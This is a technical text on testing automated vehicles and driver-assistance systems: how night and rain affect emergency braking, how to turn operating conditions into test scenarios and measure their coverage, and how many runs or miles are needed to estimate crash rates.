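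AAA took a simpler approach in 2021, using a nozzle on the car to spray one litre of water a minute over the windscreen. On a windscreen of about 1.2 square metres, that equals rainfall of 50 millimetres per hour, the boundary between heavy and violent rain. A moving car also drives into drops, so on a real road its windscreen would get this much water in lighter rain. The spray tested only the camera behind the windscreen, because the road and the radar stayed dry and there was no rain in the air ahead.

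Testers may have to wait for other conditions to occur naturally. Boyapati, Eddy and Seitz, in *Automated Vehicles and Adverse Weather Phase 3*, describe tests for the US Federal Highway Administration in which they used wind generators in summer and returned to the track in winter for snow, ice and tyre ruts. Natural weather affects every sensor and the road at the same time, as it would in service. Because the weather varies, it helps to record the conditions during every run and to make the comparison runs in clear weather as soon as possible afterwards.

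Simulation can produce any combination of light and weather on demand, but the simulated sensors need checking in each kind of weather. For fog, a tester can place the same target in simulated fog and in real fog of the same visibility, then compare the distances at which the detection software first finds it.

### The same encounter by day and by night

The experiments described here tested driver assistance systems. A driverless car that combines lidar, radar and cameras may respond differently to darkness or rain. The Mcity assessment by Liu and colleagues covered only daytime driving in fair weather, so it does not show whether this is the case.

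In AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), four cars approached an adult dummy at 40 km/h on a dry track. The dummy crossed at 5 km/h, timed to be hit if the car did not slow. Each car made five runs in daylight and five at night, using low-beam headlights with no street lighting. AAA then repeated the runs with the dummy in the high-visibility clothing that road workers wear. The cars hit the dummy in this many runs out of five:

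| Car | Day, ordinary clothes | Day, high-visibility | Night, ordinary clothes | Night, high-visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Toyota Camry | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chevrolet Malibu | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Tesla Model 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total out of 20 | 2 | 1 | 8 | 7 |

With ordinary clothes, collisions rose from two in 20 trials by day to eight in 20 at night. If darkness had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about one time in 15. The Honda and the Chevrolet account for the whole increase, so the average increase describes none of the four cars well.

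The Tesla's daytime result also depended on the test driver, who released the accelerator when the car gave a warning. Automatic braking did not come on in any of the five daytime runs with ordinary clothes. The car slowed only because its electric motor acts as a weak brake when the driver releases the accelerator. A test of a driverless car would have no driver to do this.

Results for one model year can quickly become outdated. When AAA ran the same night test in 2019 on earlier versions of these cars, all 16 runs ended in a collision.

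The largest study, *Pedestrian automatic emergency braking responses to a stationary or crossing adult mannequin* (Kidd, Riexinger and colleagues, 2024), covers 5,894 IIHS trials with 212 vehicles. The researchers estimated that an average system could brake in time to avoid the dummy at speeds below 67 km/h by day or at night with high beams, but only below 49 km/h at night with low beams. These estimates are too optimistic for the full set of trials because they leave out those in which automatic braking never came on.

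Kidd and Spivey's smaller experiment shows how light can interact with clothing. Three cars approached a dummy at 40 km/h under every combination of three lighting levels (0, 10 and 20 lux), four outfits and two crossing directions, plus two cases with high beams. The Subaru Forester hit the dummy in 2 per cent of trials, the Honda CR-V in 84 per cent and the Mazda in 88 per cent. Street lighting helped the Honda when the dummy wore plain black or white clothes. When the dummy wore a reflective jacket or reflective strips, the Honda did not brake at any lighting level. The researchers suggest that strips on black clothing may break up the human shape that the software is designed to recognise.

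### The same encounter with a dry and a wet windscreen

In its 2021 windscreen-spray experiment, AAA drove three cars with driver assistance systems towards a stationary soft dummy car. AAA planned four dry runs and four sprayed runs for each car at each of two speeds.

| Speed | Collisions, dry windscreen | Collisions, sprayed windscreen |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 0 of 12 | 2 of 10 |
| 35 mph | 2 of 12 | 4 of 12 |

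AAA reports that 17 per cent of sprayed runs at 25 mph, or two out of 12, ended in a collision. The correct figure is 20 per cent, because AAA stopped testing the Toyota RAV4 at that speed after two collisions to avoid damaging it.

The RAV4 was also the only car that the spray clearly affected. Across both speeds, it hit the target in five of six sprayed runs and in none of eight dry ones, a difference that chance alone would produce about once in 330 times. The other two cars together had one collision in 16 sprayed runs and two in 16 dry ones.

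In AAA's tests at 25 mph, the RAV4 issued its warning about 23 metres from the target with or without spray, so the water did not delay its first detection. In one sprayed run the car also started braking as early as it had in the dry, but it still hit the target at 11.7 mph. The spray may have made the system lose track of the target or brake less firmly.

AAA made the sprayed runs straight after the dry runs, which kept the sun in a similar position. However, anything else that changed during the session, such as brake temperature, would look like an effect of the water. Alternating dry and sprayed runs would avoid this problem. Whatever the order, the comparison with dry runs is essential. Boyapati and colleagues include a photograph of a car deviating into work-zone barrels in baseline conditions. A tester who had tested only in bad weather might have blamed the weather for this failure.

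### Combining conditions without too many runs

The number of test cases grows quickly when conditions vary together. Suppose a tester chooses four factors with three values each:

- light: day, street-lit night or unlit night
- visibility: clear, 200 metres or 50 metres
- road surface: dry, wet or icy
- the dummy's clothing: dark, white or reflective strips

Four factors with three levels each give 81 combinations, or 810 runs at ten runs per combination, before the tester varies any speeds or distances.

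With three settings for each of the four factors, changing one factor at a time from a starting case takes only nine cases. This makes the cause of a change easy to identify but misses effects that appear only when factors are combined. If AAA had tested this way, starting from daylight and ordinary clothes, it would have found that high-visibility clothing made no difference to the Honda Accord's performance and that darkness made it worse. It would not have tested high-visibility clothing in the dark, where the Honda hit the dummy every time.

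It is also possible to cover every pair of values with nine cases:

| Case | Light | Visibility | Road | Clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Clear | Dry | Dark |
| 2 | Day | 200 m | Wet | White |
| 3 | Day | 50 m | Icy | Reflective |
| 4 | Street-lit night | Clear | Wet | Reflective |
| 5 | Street-lit night | 200 m | Icy | Dark |
| 6 | Street-lit night | 50 m | Dry | White |
| 7 | Unlit night | Clear | Icy | White |
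| 8 | Unlit night | 200 m | Dry | Reflective |
| 9 | Unlit night | 50 m | Wet | Dark |

Any two values from different columns appear together in exactly one row. For example, unlit night and reflective clothing appear together in case 8. If the vehicle crashes in that case, the tester still has to find the cause, and can do so by changing one factor at a time to see which change prevents the crash. This design can miss a failure that needs three particular conditions at once. The tester also has to adjust it when some pairs cannot occur together, such as heavy rain and a dry road.

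Testers can also run fewer trials by stopping a case early. Kidd and Spivey allowed up to three trials per case but stopped after two if the car had barely slowed in both or had nearly stopped in both. They ran 167 trials instead of a possible 234. Stopping early works for finding large differences between conditions, but not rare failures.

To estimate how often the vehicle would crash in service, the tester has to weight each condition by how often the encounter happens in it. Here is an invented example for a pedestrian crossing:

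| Condition | Share of encounters | Share of runs ending in a crash | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry day | 70% | 0.5% | 0.35% |
| Wet day | 10% | 1% | 0.10% |
| Dry night | 16% | 2% | 0.32% |
| Wet night | 4% | 10% | 0.40% |

The weighted crash share is 1.17 per cent, compared with 3.4 per cent for a simple average of the four conditions. Wet nights account for about a third of the crashes but only 4 per cent of encounters. The weights should be based on encounters with pedestrians rather than hours of driving, because fewer people may be out walking on a wet night. The recorded traffic that de Gelder and colleagues use to find scenarios can supply these weights if the recordings include light and weather conditions. A tester should still report each condition separately, since a serious weakness in a rare condition can have little effect on a weighted average.

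### At the edge of the operational design domain

Khastgir's specification requires an automated driving system to monitor the conditions around it. When conditions approach or cross a limit, the system may reduce its top speed, switch to a restricted mode or bring the vehicle to a safe stop. In one of Khastgir's examples, a vehicle may travel at up to 70 mph in dry weather but only 40 mph in rain. A dispatcher can also make the decision, so a test of a driverless taxi service may have to include the staff who monitor the fleet.

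Suppose the domain allows rain of up to 10 millimetres per hour, the limit that Khastgir gives for a trial in London's Olympic park. The tester can check the limit with three cases:

1. Rain falls steadily at 8 millimetres per hour. The vehicle should complete the trip, and if it refuses, its real domain is narrower than its developer has stated.
2. Rain increases from 8 to 15 millimetres per hour during the trip. The tester records how soon the vehicle responds, how smoothly it slows and where it stops. A stop in a live lane during a downpour could lead to another crash.
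3. Rain is already falling at 15 millimetres per hour when the passenger requests the trip. The vehicle or its operator should decline.

The tester also needs to allow for uncertainty in the rainfall, because rain may fall at different rates on the car and on a gauge beside the track. One option is to accept either response when the measured rate is between 8 and 12 millimetres per hour, provided the tester sets this range before the first run.

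In the second case, the tester can move a child dummy into the road while the vehicle is slowing down or pulling over. Outside its domain, the vehicle must still avoid people on its way to a safe stop. The tester should score this encounter separately from the decision to stop, since a vehicle could handle one well and the other badly.

Slowing down is enough only if the vehicle can stop within the distance at which it detects a hazard. With the friction values and half-second reaction time used earlier, a car that can detect a child 20 metres away should drive no faster than 26 mph on a wet road and 13 mph on ice. Ice is particularly hard to test because a thin, clear layer can look like wet asphalt in a camera image. A tester can lay a short icy patch well before the crossing and see whether the car slows after its wheels slip.

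## Turning the operating conditions into test cases

An operational design domain such as "city streets with a 30 mph limit, by day, in fair weather" allows endless different encounters. The tester has to reduce these to a finite list of test cases that a track crew or simulator can run.

### From a description in words to fixed values

Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018), in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, proposed three levels of detail, which later researchers have widely adopted. They call them functional, logical and concrete scenarios. Here is how a cut-in might look at each level:

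| Level | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | A description in words | A slower car moves into the lane ahead of the vehicle under test |
| Logical | A range for each detail | Closing speed 0 to 15 m/s, gap 5 to 55 m, lane width 3.0 to 3.7 m |
| Concrete | One value for each detail | Closing speed 10 m/s, gap 12 m, lane width 3.5 m |

Experts describe hazards in words, but a simulator needs numbers in a fixed format. The ranges of values can come with probabilities and with rules that link one detail to another. In Menzel and colleagues' example, a car follows a truck round a motorway bend, so the truck must be ahead of the car. Without that rule, a computer picking values at random would sometimes put the truck behind.

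A concrete scenario becomes a test case when the tester adds what the vehicle should do. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) defines a test case as a scenario with pass and fail criteria. Menzel and colleagues also want each written case to include an identifier, the system version, the environmental conditions and the other road users' movements over time.

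Details can get lost between the levels. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) notes that the operational design domain is also described both in words and as ranges, and calls a mismatch between the two a major source of gaps. If the wording allows all city streets but the ranges cover only speed, lane width and traffic density, no test case will include tram tracks.

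The word "concrete" can also mislead. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) explains that it can mean either a value for each listed detail or the full path of every road user. Two laboratories could both set a closing speed of 10 m/s and a gap of 12 metres, yet stage different encounters because a car changes lane in two seconds at one laboratory and four at the other. Liu and colleagues prevented this by making the lane-changing car follow a sine-shaped path at constant speed.

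### Describing the scene in layers

Scholtes, Westhofen and colleagues (2020), in *6-Layer Model for a Structured Description and Categorization of Urban Traffic*, sort the contents of a scene into six layers. A tester can use them as a checklist:

| Layer | Contents | A detail to vary |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Road and traffic guidance | Lanes, markings, permanent signs, traffic lights | Lane width |
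| 2. Roadside structures | Buildings, plants, guardrails, street lamps | Height of a hedge at a junction |
| 3. Temporary changes | Roadwork signs, covered markings, a fallen tree | Length of a closed lane |
| 4. Moving objects | Vehicles, people and animals, even when standing still | Gap and closing speed |
| 5. Environment | Light, rain, wind, state of the road surface | Road friction |
| 6. Digital information | Colour of the traffic lights, radio messages, mobile coverage | Moment when the light changes |

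Some items move to a different layer when their state changes. A falling tree belongs in layer 4, but once it lies across the road it belongs in layer 3. An older five-layer version has a separate layer for signs and markings but none for digital information, so testers should state in their reports which version they used.

The layers also help a tester decide what to leave out. Scholtes and colleagues note that a test of planning software alone can ignore roadside structures and weather, while a test of perception cannot. A black-box test of a whole car needs all six, because a building in the background might affect what the camera detects. The model doesn't indicate which details matter most, so the tester still has to choose them.

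### Where scenarios come from

Testers draw on four main sources, each with its own bias:

| Source | Over-represents | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Crash records | Crashes serious enough to report, and human faults such as falling asleep | Near misses, failures peculiar to automated vehicles, exact speeds and distances |
| Recorded everyday driving | Routine traffic in the places and weather where someone recorded it | Rare conflicts |
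| Expert hazard lists | Dangers that the experts have met or can imagine | Unexpected combinations, and how often each danger occurs |
| Automatic search or generation | Whatever the program maximises, often collisions | Ordinary encounters and realistic behaviour before a crash |

Crash records show which encounters injure people. Di Lillo, Triscari and colleagues (2024), in *Performance assessment of ADAS in a representative subset of critical traffic situations*, used the reinsurer Swiss Re's crash databases to choose track tests for automatic braking. They selected scenarios by both frequency and severity, because frequency alone would leave out rare but serious crashes. The cars' rankings also depended on where the crash records came from. When the same track results were weighted by American instead of European crash statistics, one car fell from second to eighth of 13 at avoiding pedestrians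 and cyclists, and another rose from eighth to second.

Language models can now do much of the work of converting crash reports into test cases. In *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL*, Safa, Jiang and Zheng (2026) gave GPT-4o mini written summaries and sketches from a US crash database. The model filled in a structured form with the weather, the type of road, and each vehicle's position and manoeuvre. A separate program turned the form into scenarios for the CARLA simulator and produced 2,000 variations of each. When the model's forms were checked against handwritten ones for 50 crashes, accuracy ranged from 97 per cent for the vehicles to 100 per cent for the road and the environment.

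This accuracy covers only the categories on the form and doesn't extend to the numbers in the simulation. If a report gives no speed, the program uses 10 m/s. It sets every night-time crash at 22:00, and if the report omits the vehicles' relative direction, it makes the other vehicle oncoming. Many of the 2,000 variations may therefore differ from the original crash in ways that nobody can check. The form's published grammar also lists only cars and trucks as road users.

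*Chat2Scenic* (2026) uses a language model to turn regulators' test descriptions into simulator scripts, building each script one block at a time. Earlier methods relied mainly on simplified descriptions. A script that runs without errors can still misrepresent the regulation, so someone who knows the regulation should check the script against it.

Recorded driving supplies the missing numbers. *Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches* (2021) describes how analysts find an encounter in a recording, measure its details and assign it to a scenario whose ranges it fits. If no scenario fits, they create a new one. *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021) contains cases from recordings of German motorways, selected to match the UN regulation on automated lane keeping. Liu and colleagues extracted 11,701 cut-ins from a public dataset to find out which gaps and closing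 speeds occur.

Even a large dataset may contain few examples of a rare danger. In *SCOUT*, Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues (2025) checked recordings of automated driving against 95 types of conflict from a US study of ordinary drivers. They observe that such datasets are uneven because some conflicts are rare, not because of poor data collection. Recording more of the same kind of driving is therefore an expensive way to fill the gaps.

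Experts can add dangers that have not happened yet, such as a new type of delivery robot blocking a crossing. Published guidance covers only part of this work. According to BSI, ISO 34502, the international standard for scenario-based safety evaluation, applies to limited-access highways and excludes misuse and cybersecurity. Testers on city streets can use its method but need other sources for the hazards.

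An automatic search varies the details of a scenario and keeps the versions that bring the vehicle closest to a crash. Generative models learn from example scenarios and produce new ones. *TrafficAlign* (2026) describes a language model trained on scenarios reconstructed from real driving videos. In tests on three driving systems, its scenarios led to a collision rate up to 10.8 per cent higher than scenarios from ChatScene, an earlier method. The higher collision rate shows that the scenarios are harder, but doesn't show that they are more realistic.

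### A cut-in with numbers

Suppose the vehicle under test is travelling at 20 m/s when another car enters its lane 12 metres ahead at 10 m/s. The closing speed is 10 m/s. To avoid a collision, the vehicle has to reduce this to zero before the gap closes.

If the vehicle brakes at a constant rate a, a closing speed of v falls to zero in v/a seconds. The average closing speed over that time is v/2, so the gap shrinks by v²/(2a). Setting this equal to the available gap d gives the required deceleration:

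a = v²/(2d)

The required deceleration here is 10²/(2 × 12), or about 4.2 m/s², assuming that the other car keeps its speed and the brakes act immediately. With the half-second reaction time used earlier, the gap shrinks by 5 metres to 7 metres before braking starts, and the required deceleration rises to 7.1 m/s².

The road surface limits how hard the vehicle can brake. With the earlier friction values, the limit is 7.8 m/s² on dry asphalt and 4.9 m/s² on wet asphalt. In the table, a case is trivial if it needs a deceleration of less than 1 m/s², which a driver could achieve by little more than easing off the accelerator. A case is unavoidable if the required deceleration after half a second exceeds the limit.

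| Closing speed | Gap | Required, braking at once | Required, after half a second | Dry road | Wet road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s | 30 m | 0.1 m/s² | 0.1 m/s² | Trivial | Trivial |
| 5 m/s | 20 m | 0.6 m/s² | 0.7 m/s² | Trivial | Trivial |
| 10 m/s | 20 m | 2.5 m/s² | 3.3 m/s² | Demanding | Demanding |
| 10 m/s | 12 m | 4.2 m/s² | 7.1 m/s² | Demanding | Unavoidable |
| 12 m/s | 12 m | 6.0 m/s² | 12.0 m/s² | Unavoidable | Unavoidable |

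"Unavoidable" here means that braking alone cannot prevent the collision, since the vehicle might be able to swerve into an empty lane. The tester also has to state when the gap was measured. Liu and colleagues measure it when the other car begins to move sideways. If that car takes another second to reach the lane line, a gap of 22 metres by their definition is 12 metres in this table.

A test that counts only collisions should leave out unavoidable cases, because even a perfect vehicle would fail them. The alternative is to score them by impact speed. In the last row, a vehicle that waits half a second and then brakes as hard as a dry road allows hits the other car at a closing speed of 7.1 m/s, compared with 12 m/s if it never brakes. Impact energy depends on the square of the closing speed, so braking reduces the energy by about two-thirds. The tester should not excuse a vehicle that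 itself made the crash unavoidable, for example by rushing past a queue of slow cars.

Liu and colleagues classify cut-ins by comparing the braking each one needs with how hard human drivers braked in recorded cut-ins. A cut-in is trivial if it needs no more braking than the gentlest fifth of those responses, and high-risk if it needs braking as hard as the hardest 1 per cent. Low-risk and medium-risk cases lie in between, and an infeasible case needs more braking than any recorded driver used. They exclude the trivial and infeasible groups and sample the high-risk group most densely, which gives 36 cut-in cases. However, an automated vehicle that reacts faster and brakes harder than the recorded drivers might avoid some of the crashes excluded as infeasible.

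Regulators also limit what a vehicle has to handle. UN Regulation 157 requires an automated system to avoid collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable" and preventable. *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles* (2025), a review by de Gelder and colleagues, describes a method that treats the range containing 99 per cent of recorded values as foreseeable. It assumes that details such as gap and closing speed vary independently. If drivers leave more room when they are much slower than the car behind, the ranges will include combinations that almost nobody produces. A later method avoids this assumption by using the recorded combinations.

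### What coverage means

Test cases cover the operating domain if every relevant situation in it resembles at least one case closely enough for the test to reveal a failure. The review by de Gelder and colleagues distinguishes coverage from completeness, which is whether each scenario includes all the details that matter. For example, a set of cases could cover every type of junction but be incomplete because none specifies the lighting.

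Testers can measure coverage by listing labels such as "roundabout", "cyclist" and "rain" and counting how many have at least one scenario. They can also divide the range of each detail into bands and count the bands that contain a test case. Developers can measure how many of the driving software's artificial neurons activate during the tests, but an outside tester cannot see the neurons. The review concludes that no single measure is enough.

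The coverage percentage depends heavily on how the tester counts. Suppose the tester divides closing speed and gap into five bands each, which gives 25 combinations. Five well-chosen cases can include every speed band and every gap band. Coverage is then 100 per cent if the tester counts speed bands and gap bands separately, but only 20 per cent if the tester counts combinations. If the tester halves the width of the bands, there are 100 combinations and the same five cases cover 5 per cent of them.

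Liu and colleagues assume that a vehicle that passes one case will also pass similar cases, and they use this neighbourhood of similar cases instead of fixed bands. They make the neighbourhood smaller for harder cases and add cases until they reach 95 per cent confidence. However, their calculation sets the chance of a hidden failure inside a passed neighbourhood to zero, so the 95 per cent depends on their assumption about similar cases. Their own left-turn results cast doubt on this assumption, because if the same case can end differently from run to run, one pass is weak evidence about its neighbours.

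Unknown situations remain even at 100 per cent coverage, because testers can only measure coverage against a list somebody wrote. The 95 conflict types that Yildiz and colleagues used come from human driving, so they may omit mistakes that only automated vehicles make. In simulation, Liu and colleagues found that Autoware stopped unexpectedly at certain roundabouts, a fault that its developers then corrected.

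Crash statistics can also overstate coverage. The scenarios in the Mcity assessment cover crash types that made up 63.3 per cent of crashes reported in the surrounding county in 2021, but the test cases do not necessarily reproduce that share of crashes, because fewer than 200 left-turn cases have to represent every left-turn crash.

A low percentage isn't always a fault either, because some combinations, such as the review's example of rain inside a tunnel, don't need to be tested. A tester should publish the list, the bands and the empty combinations along with the percentage, so that readers can judge which gaps matter.

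### Cases that no real driver would produce

A program that searches for collisions may find them by making other drivers behave absurdly. In *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared crashes from two earlier scenario generators with reconstructions of real crashes. Real drivers braked harder as the collision approached, while the generated drivers mostly kept accelerating. Developers who adjust a vehicle to avoid such unrealistic collisions may make it too cautious in normal traffic.

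Peng and colleagues based their own generator on records of real crashes. Drivers' emergency responses took up 22 per cent of the generated crash sequences, compared with 32 per cent in real crashes. Without the crash records, the figure fell to 12 per cent. The records therefore made the behaviour more realistic, but the generated drivers still reacted too little.

*Evaluating Physical Consistency and Plausibility in Generative Scenario Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) argues that, besides realistic output, test engineers need evidence that they can steer a scenario generator towards the variation they want and that a real vehicle could follow the paths it produces. A simple physical check is to reject any path that needs more acceleration or braking than the tyres can provide.

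Di Lillo and colleagues measured realism with a model trained on recorded driving, and all their test scenarios scored as realistic. Using such a model as a filter may remove rare but real behaviour, such as a driver falling asleep. A tester can reduce this problem by keeping any unusual case that matches a documented crash.

### Developers who know the test

If a tester publishes every speed and distance, a developer can adjust the vehicle to pass those cases without making it safer between or beyond them. Di Lillo and colleagues provide indirect evidence of this. They tested 12 production cars and a prototype, mostly at higher speeds than Euro NCAP's published tests used at the time. For example, their test vehicles approached a stationary car at 55 to 125 km/h, while Euro NCAP used 10 to 80 km/h.

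The researchers chose cars they expected to be among the safest, but one scored zero for avoiding collisions with other cars, and two others scored zero for avoiding pedestrians and cyclists. Tuning to the published tests could explain these results, but so could the greater difficulty of braking from high speed. Luminar, a lidar manufacturer, funded the study, and a prototype that used only lidar performed best. The researchers state that Luminar had no part in the design or analysis.

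A tester can check whether a vehicle has been tuned to the published cases by comparing its results on them with its results on secret cases of similar difficulty. For example, a closing speed of 11 m/s with a gap of 14 metres requires braking at 7.1 m/s² after a half-second delay, as does a closing speed of 10 m/s with a gap of 12 metres. A vehicle that reliably passes the published case but often fails the secret one may have been tuned, although the tester would need several such pairs to rule out chance.

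Manufacturers cannot check a secret test in advance, and outsiders cannot judge whether it is fair until the tester publishes it. Once the test is public, the tester needs new cases for the next vehicle, which makes results from different years harder to compare.

Wider ranges also require more runs. Di Lillo and colleagues skipped some by assuming that a car whose brakes did not respond in daylight would fail the same test at night. This assumption is risky, because the Tesla in AAA's pedestrian tests never braked automatically in daylight but avoided the dummy in most of its night runs.

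Training on test cases can make a vehicle safer. In *TrafficAlign*, driving systems trained on the generated scenarios had up to 36.1 per cent fewer collisions in scenarios held back from training. But once a system has been trained on a case, passing it is no longer good evidence of how the vehicle will handle new situations.

### Easy cases that raise the score

A long list of easy cases can hide large differences between vehicles. Suppose two vehicles take a test with 90 easy cases and 10 demanding ones, and both pass all the easy cases. If one fails five demanding cases and the other fails one, they score 95 and 99 per cent overall, but 50 and 90 per cent on the demanding cases.

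Peng and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested five planners, the part of the driving software that chooses a path and speed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the planners' scores differed by 0.08 in recorded everyday scenes and by 0.58 in generated crashes and near-crashes. The harder cases made the planners easier to tell apart, but their ranking might differ on real roads, where other drivers would react to the vehicle.

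Reporting a separate score for each level of difficulty solves this problem, but each score then comes from fewer runs and is less certain unless the tester adds more runs. Keeping some trivial cases is better than removing them all, because they show whether a vehicle brakes hard for a car that has cut in 30 metres ahead and poses no danger.

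## How many runs are needed to estimate a crash rate

Suppose a tester repeats one test case n times and the vehicle under test never crashes. It may still have some probability p of crashing in each run and have been lucky so far. The probability of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with the result, the tester sets this probability to 5 per cent and solves for p:

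p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This value is the 95 per cent upper bound on the crash probability. When n is above about 30, it is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Clean runs | Upper bound on crash probability |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

At Mcity, Liu and colleagues ran each case three times. A vehicle that crashes in 63 per cent of runs will still complete three in a row without a crash one time in 20, so three crash-free runs rule out only very high crash rates.

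The 95 per cent confidence level means that if a tester used this method on many vehicles, the upper bound would fall below the true crash probability at most one time in 20. To state the probability that a particular vehicle is safe, the tester would also need an estimate, made before the test, of how likely that vehicle was to be safe.

A tester can pool runs from different cases, but the bound then applies to the average crash probability across those cases. Autoware completed 150 runs at the simulated crosswalk without a crash, three in each of 50 cases, which puts its average crash probability below 2 per cent. With only three runs per case, the probability in any single case could still be as high as 63 per cent.

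### Runs that are not independent

The formula assumes that the crash probability p is the same in every run and that the runs are independent. Suppose a car crashes whenever low sun shines into its camera and never otherwise. If the tester makes 59 runs on one cloudy afternoon, all 59 will finish without a crash, but they sample the weather only once. Similarly, if the platform carrying the dummy starts late throughout a session, every run in that session may be easier than planned. In a simulator that repeats itself exactly, 299 runs from the same random seed are identical and provide no more information than one.

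Software can also link the results of different runs. A car that stores what it detected on earlier runs may slow down on its tenth approach to a crosswalk because it has a record of the dummy there. Cars with the same software share its faults, so one bad map update can make several of them crash on the same day.

A rough correction is to replace n with a smaller effective number of runs, n/(1 + (m − 1)r), where m is the number of runs per session and r measures how strongly results within a session resemble each other, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). For 60 crash-free runs, six on each of ten days, with r at 0.2, the effective number is 30, and the upper bound on the crash rate rises from 4.9 to 9.5 per cent. A tester cannot estimate r from a series without crashes, because all the results are the same, and has to take it from earlier tests. Spreading the same number of runs over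 more days raises the effective number.

### From runs to miles

The same calculation works for driving on public roads if each mile counts as a run. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a vehicle's rate of some event is below F per mile, it has to drive about 3/F miles without that event.

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this to deaths in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the American research organisation RAND. US traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. To show a rate below that, automated vehicles would have to drive about 275 million miles without a fatality. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to drive that far. Google's fleet at the time had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles in automated mode.

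That distance is now achievable. According to Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The zero-failure formula applies only if nobody died in a crash during those miles. With one fatality, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock also asked whether a developer could prove safety by test driving before release, which cannot be determined from the miles driven by a fleet already in service.

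A mileage figure also leaves out the conditions the car encountered. Weng, Capito and colleagues (2021), in *A Finite-Sampling, Operational Domain Specific, and Provably Unbiased Connected and Automated Vehicle*, give the example of a one-mile drive from the Empire State Building to Times Square. A crash-free trip through the evening crowds gives the same bound as one on empty streets at three in the morning.

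### When crashes do occur

If a vehicle has x crashes in n miles, its estimated crash rate is x/n. The true rate could be higher or lower, because the same vehicle could have a different number of crashes if it drove the same distance again. An exact 95 per cent interval gives the range of long-run average counts that fit the observed count. If the true average were at the lower end of this range, a count at least as high as the observed one would occur only 2.5 per cent of the time, and if it were at the upper end, a count at least as low would occur only 2.5 per cent of the time.

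| Crashes observed | 95% interval for the long-run average |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.7 |
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 |
| 3 | 0.6 to 8.8 |
| 10 | 4.8 to 18.4 |
| 30 | 20.2 to 42.8 |
| 100 | 81.4 to 121.6 |

Dividing both ends of the interval for the crash count by the distance driven gives the interval for the rate. Ten crashes in 5 million miles give an estimated rate of two per million miles, with an interval from about 1 to 3.7 per million miles. For zero crashes, the upper limit on the count is 3.7 rather than 3 because this interval allows a 2.5 per cent error at each end, while the earlier bound allows the full 5 per cent at the upper end.

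Above about 30 crashes, Kalra and Paddock use a simpler approximation, x ± 1.96√x. The relative precision then depends only on the number of crashes. To estimate a rate to within 20 per cent, a tester needs (1.96/0.2)², or about 96 crashes, however many miles that takes. Kalra and Paddock calculated the distances for three kinds of event, using US rates for human drivers:

| Aim, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
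|---|---|---|---|
| Show that the rate is no higher, with no events | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show that a vehicle 20% better than humans is better | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

If a vehicle really is 20 per cent better, driving the distances in the last row gives an 80 per cent chance of showing it. For the death rate, that distance is 11 billion miles, and driving only 5 billion would reduce the chance to 50 per cent. A vehicle that is only 5 per cent better would need 215 billion miles.

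*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises RAND, Mobileye and Volvo for basing such estimates on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. With one crash, for example, the approximation gives a lower limit below zero. This objection does not affect the 275-million-mile figure, which comes from the zero-failure formula, and it makes little difference to RAND's larger figures, which all assume more than 40 deaths.

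To show that the crash probability is below 5 per cent, a tester needs 59 runs with no crash, 93 with one or 124 with two. The tester has to choose one of these plans before testing starts. If the tester plans 59 runs, sees one crash and then extends the series to 93, a vehicle with a crash probability of exactly 5 per cent has a 7.5 per cent chance of passing, above the intended maximum of 5 per cent.

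Even 10 million simulated runs can be too few to show whether a vehicle meets a crash-rate limit. Myers and Saigol (2020), in *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems*, suppose that a regulator tolerates one severe crash in 10 million encounters of a common type, and that a tester simulates 10 million of them. A vehicle exactly at the limit would have no crashes 37 per cent of the time, so a test with no crashes would not show that the vehicle is safer than the limit. Showing that at the usual 5 per cent significance level would take about 30 million runs without a crash. Two crashes are twice the tolerated number, but a vehicle at the limit would have two or more 26 per cent of the time. (Myers and Saigol give 18 per cent, which is the probability of exactly two.) Even three crashes would not show, at the 5 per cent level, that the vehicle is worse than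 the limit.

### Staging rare dangers more often

Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, attribute the difficulty to the rarity of dangerous events and the huge number of ways traffic can vary. They compare the problem to detecting a rare disease. It gets worse as vehicles improve, because a vehicle that crashes a tenth as often has to drive ten times as far to produce the same number of crashes.

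Importance sampling reduces the number of runs needed to estimate a crash rate. The tester stages dangerous encounters more often than they occur on the road, then gives each crash a smaller weight to compensate.

Suppose a dangerous cut-in occurs in one of 10,000 encounters and ends in a crash 2 per cent of the time, and that the vehicle never crashes in any other encounter. Its crash probability is 0.0001 × 0.02, or two in a million encounters. In ordinary traffic, a tester would need about 5 million encounters to see ten crashes. Instead, the tester makes 1,000 runs and stages the cut-in in half of them:

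| | Dangerous cut-in | Any other encounter |
|---|---|---|
| Share on the road | 0.0001 | 0.9999 |
| Share in the test | 0.5 | 0.5 |
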